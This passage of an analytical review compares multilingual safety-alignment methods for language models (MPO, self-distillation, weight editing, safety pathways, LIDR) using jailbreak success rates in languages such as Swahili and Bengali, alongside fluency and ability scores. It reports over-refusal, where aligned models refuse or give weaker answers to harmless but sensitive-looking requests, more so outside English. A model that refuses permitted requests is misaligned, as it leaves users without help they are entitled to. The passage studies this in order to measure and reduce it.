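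Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same MultiJail prompts in Bengali with GPT-4o as the judge, but the untrained model had an ASR of 73.02% in one study and 34.92% in the other. The generation settings or the judging procedure must have differed, so absolute rates from different papers are not comparable.

Even more surprisingly, MPO lowered the Swahili rate only to 92.38% when Swahili was in the training data, but to 56.51% in the rerun, where it was held out. The rates before training were almost identical, so the amount or strength of training seems to have mattered more than whether it included Swahili.

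### Multilingual self-distillation on the same tests

MSD had the lowest ten-language average in all four models and on both test sets. It also uses English as the standard, but it transfers the model's behavior token by token rather than through one number per pair. The teacher gets the English version of the query and an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language. The student learns to match the teacher's probability for each next token.

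Giving the models the teacher's prompt, which includes an English version of the request, makes them safer even without training. On MultiJail, it lowered Llama-3's average ASR from 21.21% to 3.75% and Qwen3's from 21.68% to 5.68%.

After training, the student no longer needs the English text. The Llama-3 student reached 2.03%, lower than its teacher's figure. The Qwen3 student's figure was higher, at 10.04%, mainly because of invalid responses in Swahili.

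To see which part of the teacher's prompt mattered, Qin and colleagues trained students with each part alone:

| What the teacher sees besides the target-language query | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English query only | 15.59% | 6.98% |
| Instruction to reason in English only | 11.59% | 8.00% |
| Both | 10.04% | 2.03% |
| A finished safe response | 11.71% | 11.55% |

Both parts helped. Showing the teacher a finished refusal worked worse than letting it reach one through its own English reasoning, especially in Llama-3.

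MSD also gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, which tend to be the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. The weighting lowered Llama-3's rate from 3.33% to 2.03%, so most of the improvement comes from the teacher's English context.

MSD succeeded in held-out languages, where training also moved the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Qin and colleagues found that the distance between them shrank by 30% in Llama-3 and 33% in Qwen3, almost as much as in the trained languages (34% and 39%).

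MSD takes longer than DPO to complete one pass over the data because the student model generates answers during training. For Llama-3 on one GPU, a pass takes 2.1 hours with MSD and 1.35 hours with DPO. When each method was given 30 minutes, MSD still reached 2.69% on MultiJail, compared with 11.09% for DPO. That comparison did not include MPO.

MSD's developers ran all of these tests, just as MPO's developers ran the original ones, and each group found that its own new method performed best. An independent comparison of the two methods would be more convincing than either set of results.

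### Smaller models and a different competitor

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) tested MPO on seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their own method, which needs no gradient training, finds neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then calculates a small change to their weights. The change moves the neurons' response to harmful prompts in weaker languages toward their response in English and keeps their response to harmless prompts nearly constant.

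The researchers translated StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, into seven languages. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, then flagged unsafe responses. Unlike the ASR in the main MPO studies, this measure does not count nonsense as a failure. The table shows the share of unsafe responses over six languages (English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Bengali and Hebrew), calculated from the published counts:

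| Model | Untrained | MPO | Weight editing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.5% | 21.1% | 19.8% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5% | 10.3% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 61.6% | 33.5% | 47.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 22.7% | 1.5% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0% | 4.8% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.1% | 8.0% | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 1.3% |

MPO was only the comparison method in this study, but it made every model safer on average and beat weight editing in all five Qwen models. It was weaker in the two Llama models. In Llama-3.2-1B, unsafe Hebrew responses rose from 109 to 135 out of 313.

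Combining MPO with weight editing gave the lowest rate of unsafe responses in six of the seven models. MPO therefore leaves some failures that weight editing can remove. In Qwen2-1.5B, for example, MPO reduced unsafe Bengali responses from 187 to 21, and adding weight editing reduced them to 1. Because the model is so small, it is hard to tell how many of the remaining 312 responses were real refusals without a count of invalid ones.

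Qwen2.5-7B is the one model that appears in all three studies, and MPO lowered its failure rate in Bengali each time:

| Study | Test set | Untrained | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | MultiJail | 73.0% | 53.7% |
| Qin and colleagues | MultiJail | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Translated StrongREJECT | 31.3% | 8.0% |

The levels differ too much to average, but the direction is the same with three sets of researchers and two kinds of judge.

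### Leaving one language out

*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also compares its method with MPO. The researchers look for pairs of neurons in neighboring layers that tend to activate together on harmful prompts, or in which changing the first neuron strongly affects the second. They call these connections safety pathways. They then train the model to imitate safe responses in English and other languages, but update only the parameters in the English pathways, which are less than 1% of the total.

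Miao and colleagues report an average ASR on five MultiJail languages of 4.58% for their method and 6.22% for MPO in Llama-3.1, and 2.29% and 7.36% in Gemma-2. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the other reruns because the MPO and untrained rates are copied from the original paper. When they measured untrained Gemma-2 in Bengali themselves, they found a rate of 13.02%, compared with 20.32% in the original paper. If their procedure generally gives lower rates, part of their method's lead comes from the measurement rather than the training.

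Their held-out experiment avoids this problem because it compares two of their own measurements. They removed one language at a time from the training data for Gemma-2, trained on the rest, and tested the model in the missing language:

| Held-out language | MultiJail: untrained | MultiJail: trained on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.02% | 7.30% |
| Korean | 10.16% | 1.90% |
| Afrikaans | 4.44% | 2.86% |
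| Hungarian | 9.21% | 4.44% |
| Nepali | 13.65% | 2.86% |

The average fell from 10.10% to 3.87%, and from 3.66% to 0.66% on AdvBench-X. Imitating safe responses in several languages can therefore improve safety in a new one without preference pairs or an English margin. Gemma-2 was already fairly safe in all five languages, so this is an easier test than Swahili in the Qwen models.

Miao and colleagues also trained on English alone. This lowered Gemma-2's average MultiJail rate from 12.32% to 3.87%, compared with 2.29% when they trained on several languages. English safety data can therefore make a model much safer in other languages that it already handles well.

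Qwen3-8B's rate was much lower when the training data included other languages (8.29%) than after English-only training (23.39%). It is unclear whether English-only training helped this model, because the paper gives its rate before training as 15.17% in one table and 28.11% in another.

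## Effects on fluency, general ability and harmless requests

A model that refused every request in Swahili would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but would be useless to Swahili speakers. Researchers therefore also test what else safety training changes. They often report the results together as "utility", which can cover fluency, language fidelity (answering in the user's language), general ability, and willingness to answer harmless requests. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

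Each of the four can change without the others. A model could keep its knowledge of history but write worse Bengali, or write excellent Bengali but refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. The main studies cover them unevenly:

| Study | Fluency | Language fidelity | General ability | Harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Only within other scores | Not measured separately | MT-Bench, M-MMLU, MGSM | Not measured |
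| Qin and colleagues | Invalid responses, within the ASR | Not measured separately | M-MMLU, MGSM | No published figures |
| Yang and colleagues | Only within other scores | Language detector on math answers | MT-Bench, MGSM, multiple-choice tests | Not measured |
| *Who Pays More for Safety?* | Only within other scores | Not measured separately | Only as a check | Helpfulness in six languages |

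M-MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, which professional translators put into 14 languages. (Qin and colleagues call it MMMLU.) A model answers with a letter, so the score doesn't measure how well it writes. On MGSM, the set of grade-school math problems, the model writes out its reasoning, but the score depends only on the final number. MT-Bench comes closest to measuring fluency, because GPT-4o rates whole answers from 1 to 10, but that single rating combines language, content and style.

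### MPO's scores by language

Zhao and colleagues ran all three tests on each of their models before and after MPO. Each cell below gives the untrained score, then the score after MPO. These are the MT-Bench results:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.31, 7.25 | 7.71, 7.83 | 7.77, 7.77 |
| Chinese | 5.38, 5.32 | 7.07, 6.81 | 7.36, 7.39 |
| Japanese | 4.88, 5.26 | 6.84, 7.07 | 6.43, 6.71 |
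| Korean | 5.22, 5.44 | 6.81, 6.88 | 6.21, 6.19 |
| Arabic | 5.43, 5.38 | 7.06, 7.05 | 6.60, 6.56 |
| Bengali | 3.98, 4.11 | 5.66, 5.78 | 4.49, 4.43 |
| Swahili | 3.98, 4.01 | 6.15, 6.16 | 2.37, 2.28 |

Nine of the 21 scores fell, but only Gemma-2's Chinese score fell by more than 0.1. Japanese scores improved in all three models. MPO did not stand out from the methods it was compared with. In Llama-3.1, it averaged 5.25, while the other methods ranged from 5.10 for imitation to 5.43 for R-DPO.

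The M-MMLU results, in percent, show slightly larger losses in Llama-3.1:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.7, 67.1 | 73.4, 73.4 | 72.5, 72.2 |
| Chinese | 51.3, 50.7 | 61.2, 61.2 | 63.9, 64.5 |
| Japanese | 47.9, 48.4 | 59.4, 58.9 | 57.7, 57.3 |
| Korean | 43.3, 42.4 | 53.8, 54.0 | 49.7, 50.5 |
| Arabic | 47.6, 47.7 | 59.1, 59.5 | 56.6, 57.1 |
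| Bengali | 41.4, 40.1 | 49.9, 49.8 | 43.2, 43.2 |
| Swahili | 40.6, 38.7 | 52.4, 52.1 | 31.5, 31.6 |

MPO lowered Llama-3.1's score by 1.9 points in Swahili and 1.3 in Bengali, the two languages where the model's safety had the most room to improve. The model's average fell from 48.54% to 47.87%. The other methods also lowered the average slightly, to between 47.73% and 48.43%, and only DPO lowered it more than MPO did.

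The published table lists the languages in a different order for some of the competing methods, so only those methods' averages can be compared. Read literally, the table would mean that DPO cut Gemma-2's English score from 73.4% to 61.2% and raised its Japanese score to 73.4%. The Korean and Arabic labels may also be reversed in the untrained and MPO rows. Qin and colleagues measured untrained Qwen2.5 at 59.7% in Korean and 52.7% in Arabic, and swapping the labels would bring the two studies within about 3 points of each other in both languages. The effect of MPO on each score would be the same either way.

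On MGSM, again in percent, one score changed far more than the rest:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0, 88.0 | 90.0, 90.8 | 87.2, 88.4 |
| Chinese | 67.2, 68.4 | 77.6, 80.4 | 82.0, 82.8 |
| Bengali | 12.4, 12.0 | 66.0, 70.0 | 35.2, 34.4 |
| Swahili | 40.8, 53.6 | 75.2, 74.0 | 6.4, 6.8 |

After MPO, Llama-3.1 solved 32 more of the 250 Swahili problems, although the MPO training data contained no math. The cause of this gain is unclear. The English margin is probably not the reason, because imitation reached 54.0% and ORPO 55.2%. Training on any Swahili responses might help the model reason in Swahili, but CPO, which also imitates Swahili responses, gained only 2.4 points.

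### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

The competing methods show why one test of general ability is not enough. In Gemma-2, imitation, CPO and ORPO had the three highest M-MMLU averages, all slightly above the untrained model's. These are also the three methods that train the model to reproduce the translated refusals. Their Bengali results on the other two tests were much worse:

| Version of Gemma-2-9B | M-MMLU, average | MGSM, Bengali | MT-Bench, Bengali |
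|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.45% | 66.0% | 5.66 |
| Imitation | 58.83% | 43.6% | 5.16 |
| CPO | 58.87% | 46.0% | 5.33 |
| ORPO | 58.91% | 49.6% | 5.22 |
| DPO | 58.34% | 67.6% | 6.26 |
| MPO | 58.41% | 70.0% | 5.78 |

The models could still choose the right letter on multiple-choice questions, but they got worse at writing out solutions in Bengali. Training them to imitate machine-translated text is a plausible cause, since DPO and MPO used the same translations without an imitation term. Llama-3.1 improved at math in Swahili, however, so imitation does not always do this kind of damage.

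This also makes bad translations a more likely explanation for LIDR's high ASRs in Bengali and Swahili.

### The 2026 rerun: MPO kept more of Llama-3's ability

The methods' results differed much more when Qin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on more data. The general-ability scores below are averages over 15 languages for M-MMLU and 11 for MGSM. MSD (self-distillation) is again the version that trains on the student's own answers.

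| Method | MultiJail ASR | PKU-SafeRLHF ASR | M-MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.21% | 15.82% | 48.17% | 56.04% |
| Imitation | 8.48% | 5.24% | 17.65% | 20.84% |
| DPO | 8.44% | 8.62% | 41.53% | 53.13% |
| rDPO | 6.09% | 6.44% | 22.86% | 51.89% |
| KTO | 6.98% | 5.11% | 33.79% | 52.36% |
| MPO | 11.84% | 4.38% | 47.87% | 54.25% |
| MSD | 2.03% | 1.78% | 48.16% | 58.11% |

On MultiJail, MPO was less safe than imitation, DPO, rDPO and KTO, but it kept more of the model's M-MMLU score, losing almost none of it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was safer than those four methods and also kept more of the model's general ability. Comparing only attack success rates would therefore undervalue MPO on this model.

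The retention term is one likely reason MPO kept more ability than DPO, since Llama-3.1 lost conversational ability without it. MPO may also have changed the model less. The researchers searched the same range of learning rates for every method but do not report which one they chose for each, so a DPO run with a lower learning rate might have kept more ability too.

This advantage did not appear in the other three models. Qwen2.5 scored 58.26% on M-MMLU before training, 58.17% after MPO and 58.04% after DPO. In Qwen3 and Llama-2, scores after either method also stayed within a point of the untrained model's. Only imitation caused large losses in all four models, though it raised Qwen3's MGSM score.

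MPO preserved average scores, but scores fell in some individual languages. Llama-3's Thai score on the math benchmark MGSM fell from 60.4% to 53.6%, or 17 fewer correct answers. Thai was not in the training data, and it is one of the languages in which MPO raised Llama-3's MultiJail ASR. DPO lowered the Thai MGSM score more, to 46.8%.

After rDPO training, Llama-3 scored 3.2% on M-MMLU in Swahili and 1.3% in Yoruba. The test has four options per question, so a model that had forgotten everything but still picked a letter would score about 25%. The rDPO-trained model must often have failed to give a usable answer, which means the collapse is probably not a loss of knowledge.

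The math results support this. rDPO left the Swahili MGSM score unchanged at 30.4%, while the M-MMLU score fell from 36.4% to 3.2%. The model could evidently still read Swahili and reason about it. It may have refused many of the knowledge questions or ignored the required answer format. Counting how many of the wrong answers were refusals would show which, and could make M-MMLU a rough test of over-refusal.

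MPO's Swahili and Yoruba scores stayed within half a point of the untrained model's, so it did not cause this problem on M-MMLU.

**MSD's gains in math scores may not reflect better reasoning.** MSD raised Qwen3-8B's MGSM average from 64.9% to 74.0%. About half of the increase came from English, which rose from 51.6% to 84.0%, and Chinese, which rose from 60.4% to 79.6%. But the model had scored 84.4% in Spanish before MSD, and it is unlikely to have been so much worse at arithmetic in English. More likely, the test often could not accept its English answers as written, for example because the reasoning ran out of space before reaching a number. MSD could have fixed that without improving the model's math.

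MSD's effect on general ability also depends heavily on what the teacher sees. These are the results for Llama-3 when the researchers changed only the teacher's extra information:

| What the teacher sees besides the target-language query | M-MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| English query only | 30.31% | 16.00% |
| Instruction to reason in English only | 34.56% | 38.62% |
| Both | 48.16% | 58.11% |
| A finished safe response | 18.58% | 30.65% |

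A teacher given a finished refusal can answer without judging the request. Qin and colleagues suggest that the student then learns a shortcut. If that shortcut is to refuse regardless of the question, it would affect harmless requests most, but the two ability scores do not show whether this happened. All four Qwen3 versions kept their general ability, so the risk depends on the model.

### Why a model that writes poor Swahili looks unsafe

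Because the ASR counts invalid responses as failures, it partly measures fluency. Qin and colleagues show how large this effect can be. After Qwen3-8B trained on the teacher's answers, its Swahili ASR on MultiJail was still 63.81%. Of those 63.81 points, 57.14 were invalid responses and only 6.67 were harmful ones. In whole numbers, that is about 180 invalid and 21 harmful responses to 315 prompts. The methods of scoring described at the start would give this one model three very different results:

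| Treatment of invalid responses | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | (180 + 21) / 315 | 63.8% |
| Count only harmful responses as failures | 21 / 315 | 6.7% |
| Leave them out entirely | 21 / 135 | 15.6% |

The researchers published the same split for both versions of MSD on both Qwen models. These are the Swahili results on MultiJail:

| Model | Version of MSD | Invalid | Harmful |
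|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on the teacher's answers | 57.14% | 6.67% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on the student's answers | 60.95% | 6.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on the teacher's answers | 39.68% | 13.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on the student's answers | 27.62% | 5.71% |

The appendices do not separate nonsense from harmful answers for MPO, DPO or the untrained models. MPO's Swahili ASR was 72.38% in Qwen3 and 56.51% in Qwen2.5, and either figure could be mostly nonsense or mostly harmful answers. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of MSD's lead over MPO in Swahili comes from fewer harmful answers.

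In the rerun, MPO cut Qwen2.5's Swahili ASR by more than 42 points, but the model's Swahili M-MMLU score barely changed (34.9% to 35.0%) and its math score fell from 14.0% to 10.8%. General-ability scores are limited evidence, but the model may have learned to produce a few Swahili refusals without becoming better at Swahili in general. That would make it safer without making it more helpful to someone with an ordinary question.

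Qin and colleagues say that invalid responses are negligible except from the Qwen models in Swahili. If that also holds for the MPO-trained models, MPO's large reduction in Llama-3's attack success rate in Swahili reflects fewer harmful answers rather than more invalid ones.

In one example from Qwen3, the prompt was a Swahili request about sexual exploitation. The untrained and DPO-trained models both took it for a question about wedding costs, then repeated a few Swahili words over and over. In its English reasoning, the MSD-trained model recognized that the request was harmful, but its Swahili reply was incoherent and unrelated to the request. All three replies were useless to the user, but only the MSD-trained model understood what the prompt was about. Qin and colleagues label the other two models' reasoning unsafe, although misunderstanding seems a better description.

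Leaving invalid responses out of the ASR would create the opposite problem, because a training method that made a model unable to write coherent Swahili could then appear safe. Reporting harmful, invalid and properly refused responses separately would avoid both problems. Running the same count on harmless prompts would show whether the model writes nonsense in general or only when it tries to refuse.

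### No direct measurement by native speakers

The "invalid" label catches only severe failures, so a refusal with bad grammar or unnatural wording can still count as safe. Zhao and colleagues made this more likely by having GPT-4o translate each response into English before it was judged, since a fluent translation can hide clumsy Swahili.

The human check by Qin and colleagues has the same limit, because the annotators read English translations. They also agreed less often on invalid responses (90.2%) than on safe (96.5%) or harmful ones (95.8%), so the label most relevant to fluency is the least reliable.

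No native speakers rated the fluency of the trained models' output in these two studies or in Yang and colleagues' work on LIDR. Native speakers did help prepare some of the test prompts, such as those in MultiJail, but that is not evidence of the quality of the answers.

### Answers in the wrong language

The ASR can also fail to show that a model refuses in the wrong language. Once GPT-4o has translated the responses into English, an English refusal of a Korean request looks the same as a Korean one. A model could therefore reach an excellent ASR by answering every request with a refusal in English. Those refusals would be safe, but a user who reads only Korean might not understand them.

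LIDR's developers measured language fidelity directly. Yang and colleagues ran a language detector on Llama-3-8B's answers to MGSM and reported how often the model answered in the wrong language:

| Version | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| LIDR, one round | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LIDR, two rounds | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

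LIDR nearly eliminated wrong-language answers in these languages, but so did training the model to imitate translated English answers, which left such errors only in German, at 0.8%. Every prompt in this test told the model which language to use, so the untrained model probably made the mistake more often in ordinary conversation.

The improvement also seems to have spread to Japanese, which was not in the training data. After one round, GPT-4 rated translated English answers above the model's own Japanese answers much less often. Yang and colleagues link this to the model replying in the wrong language less often.

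Some of LIDR's gains in conversation come from models answering in the right language more often. Llama-3's MT-Bench score rose from 5.86 to 7.12 in Russian after one round, but only from 7.51 to 7.55 in Spanish, where wrong-language answers had been rarer. Its average over six languages rose from 6.80 to 7.51 in two rounds. The average for Qwen2-7B, which seldom answered in the wrong language to begin with, rose only from 8.05 to 8.20.

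Wrong-language answers don't explain all of the improvement, however, because they can't account for Qwen2's gain in English. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on X-AlpacaEval rose from 24.4% to 34.8% in English and from 16.0% to 21.9% on average.

LIDR also left scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests almost unchanged. These are Llama-3's averages over English, Spanish, Russian, German, French and Chinese:

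| Test | What it covers | Untrained | LIDR, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 56.66% | 56.87% |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense inference | 47.24% | 47.63% |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 42.28% | 43.21% |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | Common misconceptions | 34.17% | 34.72% |

All four scores rose, but each by less than the reported standard error. This is good evidence against a large loss of ability, but only weak evidence of an improvement. Because the tests are multiple-choice, they could miss writing damage like that in Gemma-2's Bengali.

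### Text that sounds translated

Naturalness is a particular concern for LIDR because its preferred responses outside English are translations. Training could teach a model to write German that follows English word order or translates English idioms literally, features that linguists call translationese.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why translationese should not distort their results. First, according to work they cite, language models translate more naturally than older systems. Second, the model itself translated the training data, while other machine translation systems translated most of the test questions, so the two kinds of text should differ in style.

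The second argument is about whether the tests are fair, so it does not show that the trained model writes natural German. The researchers did not measure translationese in the model's answers, and they acknowledge that the model's own translations may contain artifacts that lower their quality.

The GPT-4 comparisons also can't establish whether fluency changed. The criteria for head-to-head comparisons are that an answer be in the right language, helpful, relevant, detailed and accurate. They don't mention grammar or style, so a more complete but awkward answer could win. A separate prompt for scoring single answers includes grammar and fluency among its criteria, but GPT-4 gives only one overall score, which doesn't isolate them.

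Native speakers could test this by comparing answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The comparison should include only pairs where both answers are in the right language, or a gain in language fidelity could hide a loss of naturalness.

MPO should carry less of this risk than LIDR because it contrasts two translated responses, so sounding translated doesn't distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. It still raises the likelihood of a translated refusal relative to a translated harmful answer, so the model's refusals could pick up awkward phrases from the translations.

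### Harmless requests

MPO's good scores on general ability tests don't rule out over-refusal. Questions about history or arithmetic seldom look dangerous, so a model can answer them normally and still refuse a harmless question about medicines or computer security. MPO's training data could encourage this because it contains only harmful requests. The retention term uses the English versions of the same requests, so it only indirectly protects the model's behavior on harmless ones.

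Zhao and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, though their MT-Bench scores rule out a model that refuses nearly everything. The large constant targets that lowered both the ASR and MT-Bench scores might have made the model refuse some ordinary questions, but the scores alone can't show whether they did.

Qin and colleagues recognize that a teacher could refuse too often, and say readers should consider refusal rates on harmless queries alongside the other results. But none of the paper's tables gives those rates for MPO or MSD.

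*Who Pays More for Safety?* measured how side effects of this kind differ by language in four larger models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B). It did not test MPO, but its method would be well suited to doing so.

The researchers compared each model with a copy whose weights they had changed to remove its refusal direction. They gave both versions harmless requests that look sensitive, from the XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard test sets, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then chose the more helpful answer. The cost of safety training in a language $L$ is the share of comparisons that the version without safeguards wins:

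$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{unaligned answer preferred to aligned answer} \mid L)$$

Subtracting the unaligned version's win rate in English from its win rate in another language measures how much more safety training worsens responses for speakers of that language. For example, if the unaligned version wins 45% of comparisons in English and 55% in Korean, the difference is 10 points. Both versions have the same underlying knowledge of Korean, so this design largely separates the effect of safety training from a general weakness in the language.

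Usefulness fell more in most of the non-English languages than in English, and many of them also gained less safety. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, safety improved by similar amounts across languages, but usefulness still fell more outside English. Equal attack success rates would therefore not prove that speakers of different languages get equally good service.

Refusals explained most of the loss of helpfulness on OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests lie closest to the boundary between harmless and harmful. On the other two sets, the aligned and unaligned versions usually refused about equally often, but GPT-5-mini still preferred the unaligned answers more often outside English. When both versions answered, the aligned one tended to lose because its advice was less practical or covered less, which refusal counts don't measure.

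Removing a refusal direction is an imperfect way to undo safety training. It might work better in some languages than in others, or damage other abilities, and either would distort the comparison. A study of MPO would not have this problem because the pre-MPO model is available.

Qwen3 refused few harmless requests in some languages because its safeguards often failed to activate there, not because it distinguished harmful from harmless requests well. Aziz and colleagues likewise found that models refused few harmless requests in low-resource languages but also missed many harmful ones. Once methods like MPO make refusals common in those languages, over-refusal could become more common too.

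A direct test would give the original and MPO-trained models the same harmless but sensitive-looking requests in every language. Speakers of each language could then record whether each model refused, whether it answered in the right language, and which answer was more useful.
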